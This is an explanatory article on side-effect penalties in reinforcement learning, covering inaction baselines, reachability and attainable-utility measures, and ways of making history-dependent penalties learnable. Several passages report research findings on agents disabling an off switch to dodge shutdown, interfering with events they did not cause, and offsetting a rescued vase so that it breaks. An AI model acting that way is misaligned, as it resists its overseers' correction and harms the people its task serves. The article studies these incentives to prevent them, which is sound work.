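# Optimizing side-effect penalties that depend on what a baseline policy would have done

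## What a side-effect penalty compares, and why this troubles standard reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer writes the reward to describe a task, but usually leaves out most of what they care about. The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna gave the classic toy example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent crossing a room breaks a vase in its direct path, although it could have gone around. The broken vase is a side effect, which is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task did not require.

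Designers who forbid breakages one at a time will not think of them all. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relates this to the frame problem of classical AI, the problem of specifying everything that an action does not change. A side-effect penalty is meant to cover all breakages at once by penalizing the agent for the difference between the world as it is and the world as a baseline policy would have left it. The baseline policy is some default behaviour, usually doing nothing.

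The comparison also makes the penalty hard to optimize. In general, no one can tell from a room's current state what the room would have been like if the agent had stayed still. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a reward that doesn't require this knowledge.

### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function p(z | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state z, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

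A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in states. The value of a state under π is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Write Q(s, a) for the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible ever after. These optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(z | s, a) · max Q(z, b)

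where the sum runs over next states z and the maximum over next actions b. The equation replaces a question about whole futures with a question about single steps. An agent that has the right Q needs no further planning, since it can pick the action with the highest value in each state.

Q-learning finds these values without a model of the environment. The agent keeps a table of estimates q(s, a). After each step from s by action a to z, with reward r, it moves one entry a little way towards what it has just seen:

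q(s, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(z, b) ]

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates α shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. They also assume that the mean reward "depends only on the state and action".

Standard reinforcement learning uses that assumption in two places. The first is the Bellman equation, which is defined only if r(s, a) is a single number for each pair of state and action. The second is the proof that Q-learning converges. Watkins and Dayan picture every past step as a card that records the state, action, next state, reward and learning rate. Drawing from the deck by a fixed rule defines an artificial decision process whose optimal values are exactly the learner's current table. As the deck grows,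 the average rewards and transition frequencies in the artificial process tend to those of the real one, so the table tends to Q. This requires the real process to have a fixed expected reward for each state and action. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) makes the requirement easy to see, because its proof uses a theorem about running averages whose samples all share one expected value. The samples share no such value if the same action in the same state earns 0 on some occasions and −β on others, depending on what happened long before.

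A reward may also depend on the next state, because averaging over next states still gives one number for each state and action. The reward must therefore be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest state, action and next state. Many natural rewards do not meet this requirement. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of rewarding a robot for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it, when the state records only current requests and deliveries. An environment with Markov transitions but a reward that depends on history is called a non-Markovian reward decision process.

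The assumption that transitions and rewards are Markov is sufficient for Q-learning to converge, but not always necessary. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes processes with history-dependent rewards on which Q-learning still finds the optimal action values, because those values are the same for every history that ends in the same state. Hyde and Santos (2024) write in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* that without Markov transitions and rewards, "expectations have no stable solution", which is a little too strong as a general statement. Whether Q-learning can also find the optimal action values under a side-effect penalty depends on how those values vary with history.

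### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the form that most later work uses. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline state, which is the state the environment would be in under the chosen baseline. The deviation measure d scores how far the actual state is from s′, and β sets how much that score matters. The penalty is deliberately designed to discourage side effects without forbidding them. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them, while the small gain from taking a shortcut through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

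Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) introduced the comparison with a world of inaction in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They write the objective as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R the penalty and μ a scaling factor. They bound u so that an enormous gain on the task cannot outweigh the penalty for a large impact. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. To give this world a real probability, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Later authors mostly replaced the dormant AI with a policy that always takes a "no-op" action, which does nothing. The two baselines are close but not identical because, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, the mere presence of an agent can influence its environment.

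Lindner and colleagues write the baseline as a function b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t) of the starting state, the previous state and the time. Common baselines differ in which of these inputs they use.

The starting-state baseline sets s′ₜ = s₀. It is simple, but it can go wrong when anything other than the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach states that contain it, many of which it could reach at the start. A penalty for losing these options gives the agent an incentive to take the dish away. Acting to prevent events that the agent did not cause, only to lower its penalty, is called interference. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper tests for this incentive by setting the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty remains.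 If any policy then does better from the initial state than the baseline policy does, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere.

The initial inaction baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing since the episode began. It depends on s₀ and t. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen. But suppose a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty continues until the agent puts the vase back and lets it fall. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting. It defeats the task in the vase case, but it is not always bad, since an agent that opens a door on its way out ought to close it again.

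*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop this. The baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, so it depends only on the previous state sₜ₋₁. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it off, so the agent is penalized at most once. The simple version misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the baseline already includes the breakage by the time the vase lands. To catch such effects, users of this baseline usually add inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing.

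The 2018 paper's experiments on small grids showed agents following these incentives. On the sushi belt, when penalties compared the agent's options with those in the starting state, the agent interfered every time, scoring 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. The same penalties scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline. On the vase belt, most penalties with the initial inaction baseline led the agent to rescue the vase and then put it back, while every penalty with the stepwise baseline avoided this.

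The baseline policy is used to filter out effects the agent did not cause. None of these baselines describes good conduct, and doing nothing can be disastrous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway.

### Measuring the deviation

The obvious deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It gives any irreversible change the maximum penalty, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent that must do one irreversible thing for its task then has no reason to avoid others.

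Better measures compare many quantities between s′ and s, apply a summary function to each difference x, and add up the results. The absolute difference, |x|, penalizes every change, while the truncated difference, max(x, 0), penalizes only losses relative to the baseline.

Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, takes as its quantities how easily the agent can get to each state of the environment. Let R(s; y) be the reachability of y from s: the highest expected value, over all policies, of γᵣ raised to the number of steps the journey takes, where γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability. Then

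d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

with the sum over all states y. Breaking a vase cuts off every state in which the vase is whole, and breaking two cuts off more.

Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces single states with a set of n auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Let Vᵢ(s) be the value of s for an agent that pursues auxiliary reward i as well as possible. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues,

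d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ | Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s) |

with the sum over the n rewards. Either summary function works with either set of quantities, and the choice has consequences. It may seem odd to charge an agent for becoming more able. Turner and colleagues argue for it with a case in which inaction leads to shutdown. An agent that dodges the shutdown keeps more options than the baseline leaves it, so a truncated measure charges nothing for the dodge and an absolute measure charges a lot. Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern in a test with an off switch: under the initial inaction baseline, the truncated versions of both measures disabled the switch and the absolute versions left it alone. The cost of the absolute version is that it also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

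### A vase on a belt

A simplified version of the vase belt shows numerically how the penalty conflicts with Q-learning. Time runs from t = 0 to t = 5. If nobody acts, the vase is intact through t = 2 and broken from t = 3 on. Let v = 1 if the vase is intact and v = 0 if it is broken, and suppose the deviation measure depends only on v. The state includes the vase's position and whether it is intact, but not the time. The baseline is initial inaction, and penalties are in units of β.

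| Time t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v if nobody acts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v if the agent lifts the vase off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute charge for lifting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated charge for lifting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v if the agent breaks the vase at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge for breaking, either measure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

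Suppose an agent lifts the vase off the belt with its first move and then waits. With the absolute difference, the penalty for the state "vase intact, off the belt" is 0 at t = 2 and 1 at t = 4. Both times, the agent reaches this state from the same previous state by the same action. Hyde and Santos call such a pair of observations a reward conflict, and it shows that the reward is not Markov. Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the general reason: the initial inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the episode began.

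In Q-learning, the average penalty recorded for waiting beside the rescued vase depends on when the agent waits. An agent that lifts the vase with its first move then waits through penalties of 0, 1, 1 and 1, an average of ¾. If it lifts the vase with its second move, the penalties are 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1. The estimate therefore shifts as the agent's policy changes.

The damage reaches the choice of action. Suppose the agent can also break the vase after lifting it, and has already collected its task reward. At t = 1 the best it can do is wait, at no charge, since breaking the vase would cost β at t = 2. At t = 3 the ranking is the other way round: waiting costs β and breaking costs nothing. The state is identical, so a policy that sees only the state cannot get both right. Nor does the escape in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* apply, because the optimal action values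 themselves change with the time. (The best action at t = 3 is, of course, offsetting. An agent with a clock would optimize this penalty correctly and smash the vase on schedule, so whether an algorithm can optimize a penalty is a separate matter from whether anyone should want it to.)

Truncation removes the penalty for the rescued vase, but the penalty for a broken vase is still 1 at t = 2 and 0 at t = 4, so the conflict remains in another state.

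Changing the baseline does fix this problem. Under stepwise inaction, waiting beside the rescued vase incurs no penalty at any time, because the agent did what the baseline would have done. The starting-state baseline also gives each state a fixed penalty, provided every episode starts from the same state, but it gives the agent a reason to interfere again. With no task reward, the agent is penalized at t = 3, 4 and 5 if it does nothing, and it can avoid any penalty by seizing the vase.

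### Four ways to depend on a policy

The belt penalty depends on what one fixed policy would have done, and its environment is deterministic. Other penalties depend on policies in other ways and raise different difficulties.

A penalty can depend on one run of a fixed baseline policy, as in the belt example. The only variable missing from the agent's state is then the baseline state, which evolves by its own rules whatever the agent does. Adding it to the agent's state makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process.

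In a random environment, a penalty can depend on the distribution of the baseline policy's runs. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) treat the baseline state as a random variable and consider the expected deviation from it. The penalty is then an average over all the baseline policy's possible runs. The agent has to calculate or estimate this average, and a single simulated run gives only a noisy sample of it.

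Relative reachability and attainable utility depend on the best policies for auxiliary goals, because their formulas contain a maximum over policies. Each goal is a separate control problem that must be solved before or during training. The solutions depend on the environment and not on what the agent is currently doing, so the penalty converges. Turner and colleagues prove that when the agent learns the auxiliary values alongside the main task, their penalized reward converges, and so does Q-learning with that reward.

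Finally, a penalty can depend on the agent's own current policy. Vika's post suggests applying a single penalty at the start of the episode, based on comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction. A commenter replied that the expected penalty is then a function of the whole policy, and could not see how this would help standard methods. The concern is fair because the reward changes whenever the policy does, so the Bellman equation has no fixed r(s, a).

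A single penalty can combine several of these. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by a very large number of coarse variables, and one of their measures is the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any outcome. This measure depends on both the distribution over baseline worlds with the AI off and the AI's own policy when it is on. Relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline involves both a baseline run and the best policies for reaching each state. Only the baseline run makes this penalty non-Markov. If the stepwise baseline replaces the initial inaction baseline, the agent must still learn all the reachabilities, but the penalty no longer depends on the time.

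## Keeping the penalty and adding the baseline run to the state

The most direct remedy for the belt penalty is to add the missing baseline state to the agent's state. Because the baseline policy is fixed, the agent can simulate a run of it, called the baseline run, alongside the real one. The agent can then learn with ordinary Q-learning.

The case for this approach is strong because it leaves the penalty's baseline, deviation measure and β unchanged. Most other remedies replace the baseline with one that is easier to handle, so their supporters must show that the new penalty still discourages the same things. Adding the baseline run to the state also requires no new learning algorithm or convergence proof, but it does require a larger state and some way of running the baseline.

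### The product process

Let the new state be a pair (s, s′), where s is the real state and s′ is the baseline state. Both worlds begin in s₀. At each step the agent looks at the pair and chooses an action a, which moves the real state to z with probability p(z | s, a). Meanwhile the baseline policy π′ chooses its own action a′ in s′, so the baseline state moves to z′ with probability

p′(z′ | s′) = Σ π′(a′ | s′) · p(z′ | s′, a′)

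where the sum runs over the baseline policy's actions. The agent's action appears nowhere in this formula. If the two worlds have separate chance events, the pair moves with probability

P(z, z′ | s, s′, a) = p(z | s, a) · p′(z′ | s′)

Each factor is 0 or 1 in a deterministic environment. If the environment is random, the two worlds could instead share their chance events, which would change what the penalty means.

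The reward for the step is r(s, a) − β · d(z; z′). It depends only on the latest pair, the action and the next pair, so it is Markov. The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, s′, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(z, z′ | s, s′, a) · [ −β · d(z; z′) + γ max Q(z, z′, b) ]

with the sum over next pairs and the maximum over next actions b. On the belt, the troublesome state "vase intact, off the belt" now splits into several, according to where the vase would be if nobody had acted, and no pair and action ever produce two different charges.

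Every policy has the same expected total reward in this process as under the original penalty. Therefore no policy, even one that remembers the whole history, does better than the best policy on pairs.

Researchers in formal verification use a similar construction to check properties that compare several runs of one system. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines the n-self-composition of a decision process, whose states are lists of n ordinary states and whose actions are lists of n ordinary actions. The pair process is the case n = 2, with the baseline policy always choosing the second copy's actions.

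The construction needs a baseline policy that does not depend on the agent's policy. A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues noted that the stepwise inaction baseline does not meet this condition, since it follows the agent up to the last step before switching to inaction. That baseline can be computed from the previous state, so it does not need a second run.

### When a clock is enough

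If the environment and the baseline policy are both deterministic and every episode starts in s₀, the baseline state at time t is always the same. The agent can then replace s′ with the time. One recorded episode of doing nothing provides all the baseline states s′₀, s′₁, s′₂, …, and the penalty at time t compares the real state with s′ₜ.

More generally, as Wang and Li (2025) note in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, any decision process whose rules change with time becomes one with fixed rules if each state includes the time step. They also use a broader version, which makes any history-dependent process Markov by treating the whole history as the state. That always works in principle, but a learner would almost never see the same state twice. With a deterministic baseline, the time step is the only fact about the history that must be added to the state.

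With |S| environment states and T time steps, the clock version has |S| × T states, while the pair version has up to |S|². For an environment of 1,000 states and an episode of 20 steps, the clock version has 20,000 states and the pair version up to 1,000,000. But a deterministic baseline run of 20 steps visits only about 20 baseline states, so most of those pairs never occur. If the baseline state soon stops changing, the pair version can have fewer states than the clock version. The |S|² bound matters mainly in random environments, where the baseline run can reach many different states and the time step no longer determines s′.

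The agent may need less than the full baseline state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, look for the smallest memory that makes a partly hidden process Markov. They group hidden values that give the same immediate rewards, split any group whose members lead to different groups, and stop when no more splits are needed. In one of their experiments this reduced 216 states to 25 without changing any optimal value. Their theorems assume that each visible step merely permutes the hidden values, which is false of a vase that breaks and stays broken, but the same splitting can be done by hand for the belt. It leaves three values: the baseline vase breaks in three steps, it breaks in two steps, or it will be broken at the next step. (This ignores the end of the episode. If episodes have a fixed length, the best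 action can also depend on the time left, and the agent needs a clock for that reason too.)

### Deviation measures that lose the baseline

Adding the baseline run makes the penalty learnable, but whether the baseline affects what the agent learns depends on the deviation measure.

Consider the plain difference d(s; s′) = v(s′) − v(s), where v is some measure of how good a state is or how many options it leaves open. It looks like a sensible penalty, since the agent pays when the world is worse than it would have been. But the reward for a step is then

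r(s, a) + β · v(z) − β · v(z′)

and the agent cannot influence the last term. In an episode of fixed length, that term lowers the expected total of every policy by the same amount. The agent learns to do whatever maximizes r + βv, a reward with no baseline in it.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) proved the general result in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. Part of a state is exogenous if neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the state affects it, as is true of the baseline run. If the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a remainder, the optimal value splits the same way. Their proof works backwards from the last step. The exogenous part has the same expected future whichever action the agent takes, so it comes outside the maximum in the Bellman equation. Any policy that is optimal for the remainder is therefore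 optimal for the full reward. They wanted to speed up learning in settings such as cellular networks, where swings in customer demand can hide the effect of the controller's choices.

The belt example shows how losing the baseline changes incentives. The table gives each penalty's total contribution to the agent's reward from t = 1 to t = 5, in units of β and without discounting. The totals follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

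| What happens to the vase | Plain difference | Truncated difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent lifts it off and waits | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| The agent breaks it at once | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Under the plain difference, the rescue earns a bonus of 3. Without a baseline, a reward of 1 for every step with an intact vase would give totals of 2, 5 and 0. The baseline subtracts 2 from each total, so the gaps between them stay the same. The bonus may seem welcome for a vase, but if the object is the dish of sushi and v records whether it is still there, the agent also earns 3 for taking the dish from the person who was going to eat it.

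The truncated difference gives 0 to both inaction and rescue. An identity explains why it behaves so differently:

max( v(s′) − v(s), 0 ) = v(s′) − min( v(s′), v(s) )

The first term on the right again drops out, leaving a reward of β · min(v(s′), v(s)). This rewards the agent for keeping v high, but only up to the level that the baseline world reaches. The baseline still matters because the minimum does not split into a part that depends only on s and a part that depends only on s′. The baseline also matters with a squared difference, because of the cross term −2 · v(s′) · v(s).

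### The future task method

Krakovna and colleagues develop this approach in full in a 2020 paper. They start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want other things done in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase, it can't put flowers in it later. The agent therefore gets an auxiliary reward, on top of its task reward, for remaining able to do an unknown future task.

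In each future task i, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state gᵢ, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. Let πᵢ be the best policy for reaching gᵢ, and Nᵢ(s) the number of steps πᵢ takes to reach it from s. The value of starting task i in s is Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)], which is the reachability of gᵢ from s.

Without a baseline, this reward encourages interference. The paper's test for interference, which sets the task reward to zero, has a formal version. Let

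W_π(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^T · r_aux(s_T) ]

be the value of policy π, with the sum over time steps T. There is an interference incentive if some policy π has W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀), where π′ is the baseline policy.

The paper's example has two states. Action a leads from x₀ to x₁, which the agent can't leave, and action b stays in x₀. The baseline policy always takes a. Staying in x₀ keeps both goals reachable, so it does better than the baseline policy unless x₁ is a far more likely goal than x₀. With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and equally likely goals, staying earns 0.855 after the first time step and the baseline policy earns 0.45.

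Algorithm 2 in the paper adds the baseline run. It works as follows.

1. Start the baseline run in s₀.
2. At each step T of the current task, draw a future task i and simulate two agents that both follow πᵢ. One starts from the real state s_T. The other, the reference agent, starts from the baseline state s′_T. Whichever reaches the goal first waits there for the other. The draw is worth γⁿ if both have arrived after n steps, and 0 if either never arrives.
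3. Average over many draws and multiply by β and by a weight D, which is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise. (The paper treats 1 − γ as the chance that the current task stops at any given step.) Add the result to the task reward.
4. Move the real world one step with the agent's policy and the baseline world one step with π′.

Steps 1 and 4 are the product process. Both simulated agents have arrived once the slower one has, so the value of future task i is

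Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)) ]

This formula solves a Bellman equation on pairs (Proposition 1 in the paper). The idea of the proof is that each time step brings both agents one step closer to the goal, and multiplying by the discount factor γ accounts for that step, since γ · γ^max(n, n′) = γ^max(n+1, n′+1).

The proof requires that the quickest policy for reaching the goal is also the best one when the agent has to wait for the reference agent. This is true in deterministic environments but can fail in random ones. Suppose a safe route always takes 10 steps, while a risky route takes one step half the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever. With γ = 0.9, the risky route is better for an agent on its own, with a value of 0.45 compared with 0.35 for the safe route. If the reference agent needs 10 steps, arriving early has no benefit, and the safe route is twice as good.

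In a deterministic environment the value simplifies, because raising γ to the larger of two distances gives the smaller of two values:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = min( Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′) )

This is the capped reward from the truncated difference, with Vᵢ in place of v. Averaging over all goals and applying the same identity gives the average of Vᵢ(s′) minus the relative reachability penalty d(s; s′). The first term depends only on the baseline run, so the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an initial inaction baseline, apart from the effects of the weight D. A constant relative reachability penalty accumulates for as long as the task lasts, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. But under the future task weights, a constant deviation d leads to a total penalty of βd no matter when the task ends, because the weights sum to 1 over all the steps.

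By Proposition 2, the method creates no interference incentive in a deterministic environment. The slower of the agent and the reference agent takes at least as long as the reference agent to reach any goal, so γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)) is at most γ^Nᵢ(s′) at every time step. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the baseline state, where the two sides are equal, so it collects the largest auxiliary reward available.

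The same reasoning applies to any deviation measure that is never negative and equals zero when the two states are the same, including the truncated and absolute differences. It doesn't apply to the plain difference, which can be negative. In a random environment, the argument fails when the two worlds have separate chance events, because their states can then differ even if the agent does nothing.

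The proof also gives every time step the weight 1 − γ, which assumes that the current task never ends. If the agent can end the task, it may collect more than it would by doing nothing. Suppose one option is worth 1 at the first two time steps and disappears from the baseline world at the third. An agent that does nothing collects (1 − γ)(1 + γ) for it, or 0.19 with γ = 0.9. An agent that ends its task at the second time step, while the option is still open, collects (1 − γ) + γ = 1. This is an interference incentive by the paper's definition, although the agent only hurries to finish its task and doesn't interfere with anything.

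Keeping the penalty also keeps its faults, including the incentive to offset, which the future task method inherits because it discounts. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues saw offsetting on the vase belt in agents with discounted relative reachability, among others. The undiscounted, truncated version avoided it, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and cuts off no states. The 2020 paper proposes changing the task reward, so that the agent is rewarded for every step in which the vase is intact instead of once for lifting it. On the belt with the absolute difference, any such reward above β per step makes it better to leave the rescued vase alone. It seems fair to leave this to the task reward, since keeping the vase safe is part of the task and the designer can be expected to specify it.

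Another NeurIPS reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper objected that the method needs an optimal policy for every possible goal, and asked why anyone with all those policies would still have trouble specifying rewards. But an agent may know how to reach every arrangement of a room without knowing which arrangements people would mind. The amount of learning required for so many policies is a more serious worry, and Krakovna and colleagues had to approximate the policies in their larger experiments.

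### An agent that cannot see the baseline run

The agent's policy must have access to s′, or to the time, even if the designer already computes the penalty from both states. Algorithm 2 as printed computes the reward from both states but draws the agent's action from π(s_T), which takes only the real one. The exact Q-learning agents in the paper's small gridworlds still converged to optimal policies, but in general, leaving s′ out of the policy's input brings the original problem back. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about hidden states, that adding variables can make a process Markov on paper without letting the controller observe them.

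*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) examines the case where the hidden variable is the time left in an episode. As with the belt penalty, an agent that can't observe this variable averages conflicting updates, and the resulting estimate depends on its own behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, that state seems to end the episode with probability 1/T, but if it always leaves immediately, the state seems never to end it.

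Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second is a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent that knows how much time is left learns this easily, but one that doesn't can do no better than never jumping. Learning from complete episodes instead of single steps does not help, because the best action still depends on the time left.

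The same thing happens on the belt. Suppose that the penalty is the absolute difference, and that the agent has lifted the vase off with its first move and collected its reward. With a clock, it breaks the vase at the same moment the baseline vase breaks and incurs no penalty. Without a clock, its penalty is 3β if it waits forever and β if it breaks the vase immediately. Breaking the vase with probability 0.7 at each step reduces the average penalty to about 0.83β, but no policy that sees only the real state can reduce it to zero.

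When the environment is deterministic, the agent can keep track of the baseline run by counting its own steps. Pardo and colleagues point out that elapsed time is also enough for handling a time limit that never varies. They added the remaining time as an input to PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on 19 simulated control tasks. Performance and stability improved on many of them, and PPO without this input often diverged when rewards were not discounted. In a random environment, a step count only narrows down where the baseline run might be, so the agent has to observe the simulated s′ itself or keep a probability for each state the baseline world could be in.

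## Storing the needed history in a reward machine

A step counter and a copy of the baseline state are two kinds of memory that make a history-dependent penalty learnable. Planning researchers have worked on the general problem of history-dependent rewards since the 1990s. They identify which facts about the past affect the reward and add only those to the state. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks these facts. For the belt penalty, it needs at most four states.

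### Adding just enough memory

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) defined the non-Markovian reward decision process, in which the reward at step n depends on the whole history (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ). The best action can therefore depend on that history too.

Their solution is to build an expanded process, in which each state pairs an original state with a label that summarizes the relevant past. Each action in the expanded process must lead to the same original states as before, with the same probabilities, and the old label and the new original state must determine the new label. Every history must also earn the same reward as before, although the reward now depends only on the current labelled state. Bacchus and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for such a process is also optimal for the original problem. The agent can keep its label up to date by observing the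 original states.

If the label is the whole history, the number of labels grows exponentially with the history's length, but the label can often record much less. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two states, where the agent earns a reward only the first time it reaches the second state. Adding a single bit that records whether the agent has been there before turns the two states into four and makes the reward Markov. A reward that depends on whether some fact held exactly n steps ago needs far more memory, because the label must record that fact for each of the last n steps, which takes 2ⁿ labels.

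Bacchus and colleagues write their rewards in a logic that refers only to the past, because "rewards should be earned based on what has actually happened". But a side-effect penalty depends on what would have happened under the baseline policy. The recipe still works on the belt because the number of steps taken determines what would have happened.

### What a reward machine consists of

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe the memory as an automaton that runs alongside the environment. It has these parts:

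- a finite set U of machine states, with a start state u₀ and possibly some terminal states that end the task;
- a finite set of events, and a labelling function L that takes a step (s, a, z) from state s by action a to state z and returns the events that occurred;
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state w = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, z));
- a reward function δᵣ, which gives each machine state u its own Markov reward, written δᵣ(u)(s, a, z).

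Their main example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and the task ends. If the robot breaks a decoration at any point, the task ends with no reward. This machine discourages only the side effect that the designer thought to name. With a side-effect penalty, the designer can instead use the machine's memory to track the baseline and rely on the deviation measure to penalize breakages.

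Q-learning needs little change. The agent keeps a table of estimates q(s, u, a), and each episode runs as follows.

1. Start the environment in its initial state and the machine in u₀.
2. Look at the pair (s, u) and choose an action a, usually the one with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one.
3. Take the action, observe z, and compute the reward r = δᵣ(u)(s, a, z) and the next machine state w.
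4. Update the table: q(s, u, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max q(z, w, b) ], where the maximum runs over next actions b.
5. Continue from (z, w) until the environment or the machine reaches a terminal state.

The pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process with |S| × |U| states, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof applies directly. Adding the baseline run to the state, as described earlier, gives the same structure with s′ in place of u.

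### The belt machine

An untouched vase on the belt breaks at t = 3, so a machine for this penalty only has to count 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more" steps. It moves to the next count at every step, whatever the agent does, and stays at "3 or more" once it gets there. It needs no event detectors, since taking a step is the only event that matters. Counting steps also works in the sushi gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues, because the belt there moves one square after every action.

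The table shows the penalty for each step, in units of β, given the machine state before the step and the condition of the real vase after it.

| Steps taken so far | Baseline vase after the next step | Absolute charge, real vase intact | Absolute charge, real vase broken | Truncated charge, real vase intact | Truncated charge, real vase broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | intact | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
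| 1 | intact | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | broken | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or more | broken | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting beside the rescued vase now incurs no penalty when the count is 1 and incurs a penalty of β under the absolute difference when the count is 2 or more. The two penalties go into different entries of the table of estimates, so they no longer conflict.

The last two rows are identical, and both lead to "3 or more", so a designer can merge them. The three remaining machine states match the three values found earlier by splitting the hidden states by hand. The fourth state is needed only if the reward depends on the machine state just reached, as it does for Bacchus and colleagues. In that case, a count of 2 means the baseline vase is intact, and a count of 3 means it is broken.

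In the earlier example of 1,000 environment states and 20 steps, replacing the full clock with the four-state machine reduces the number of combinations from 20,000 to 4,000, provided the agent does not also need to know the time left. The machine also stays the same size in a task with no fixed end, where the clock would grow without limit.

The same approach works for any deterministic baseline run in a finite environment if the baseline policy depends only on the current state. Such a run must eventually revisit a state, and it repeats from then on. A machine with one state for each distinct baseline state, and so at most |S| states, can therefore track the run indefinitely. If the belt delivered a new vase every ten steps, a loop of ten machine states might be enough.

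### "Counterfactual" experiences

Toro Icarte and colleagues also propose a faster algorithm that learns from what they call counterfactual experiences. After a real step from s by action a to z, the algorithm computes the reward the same step would have earned in each machine state and updates the table once for each. This is valid because the machine doesn't affect how the environment moves, and Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy. "Counterfactual" refers here to the machine state, not to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and the method has no baseline policy.

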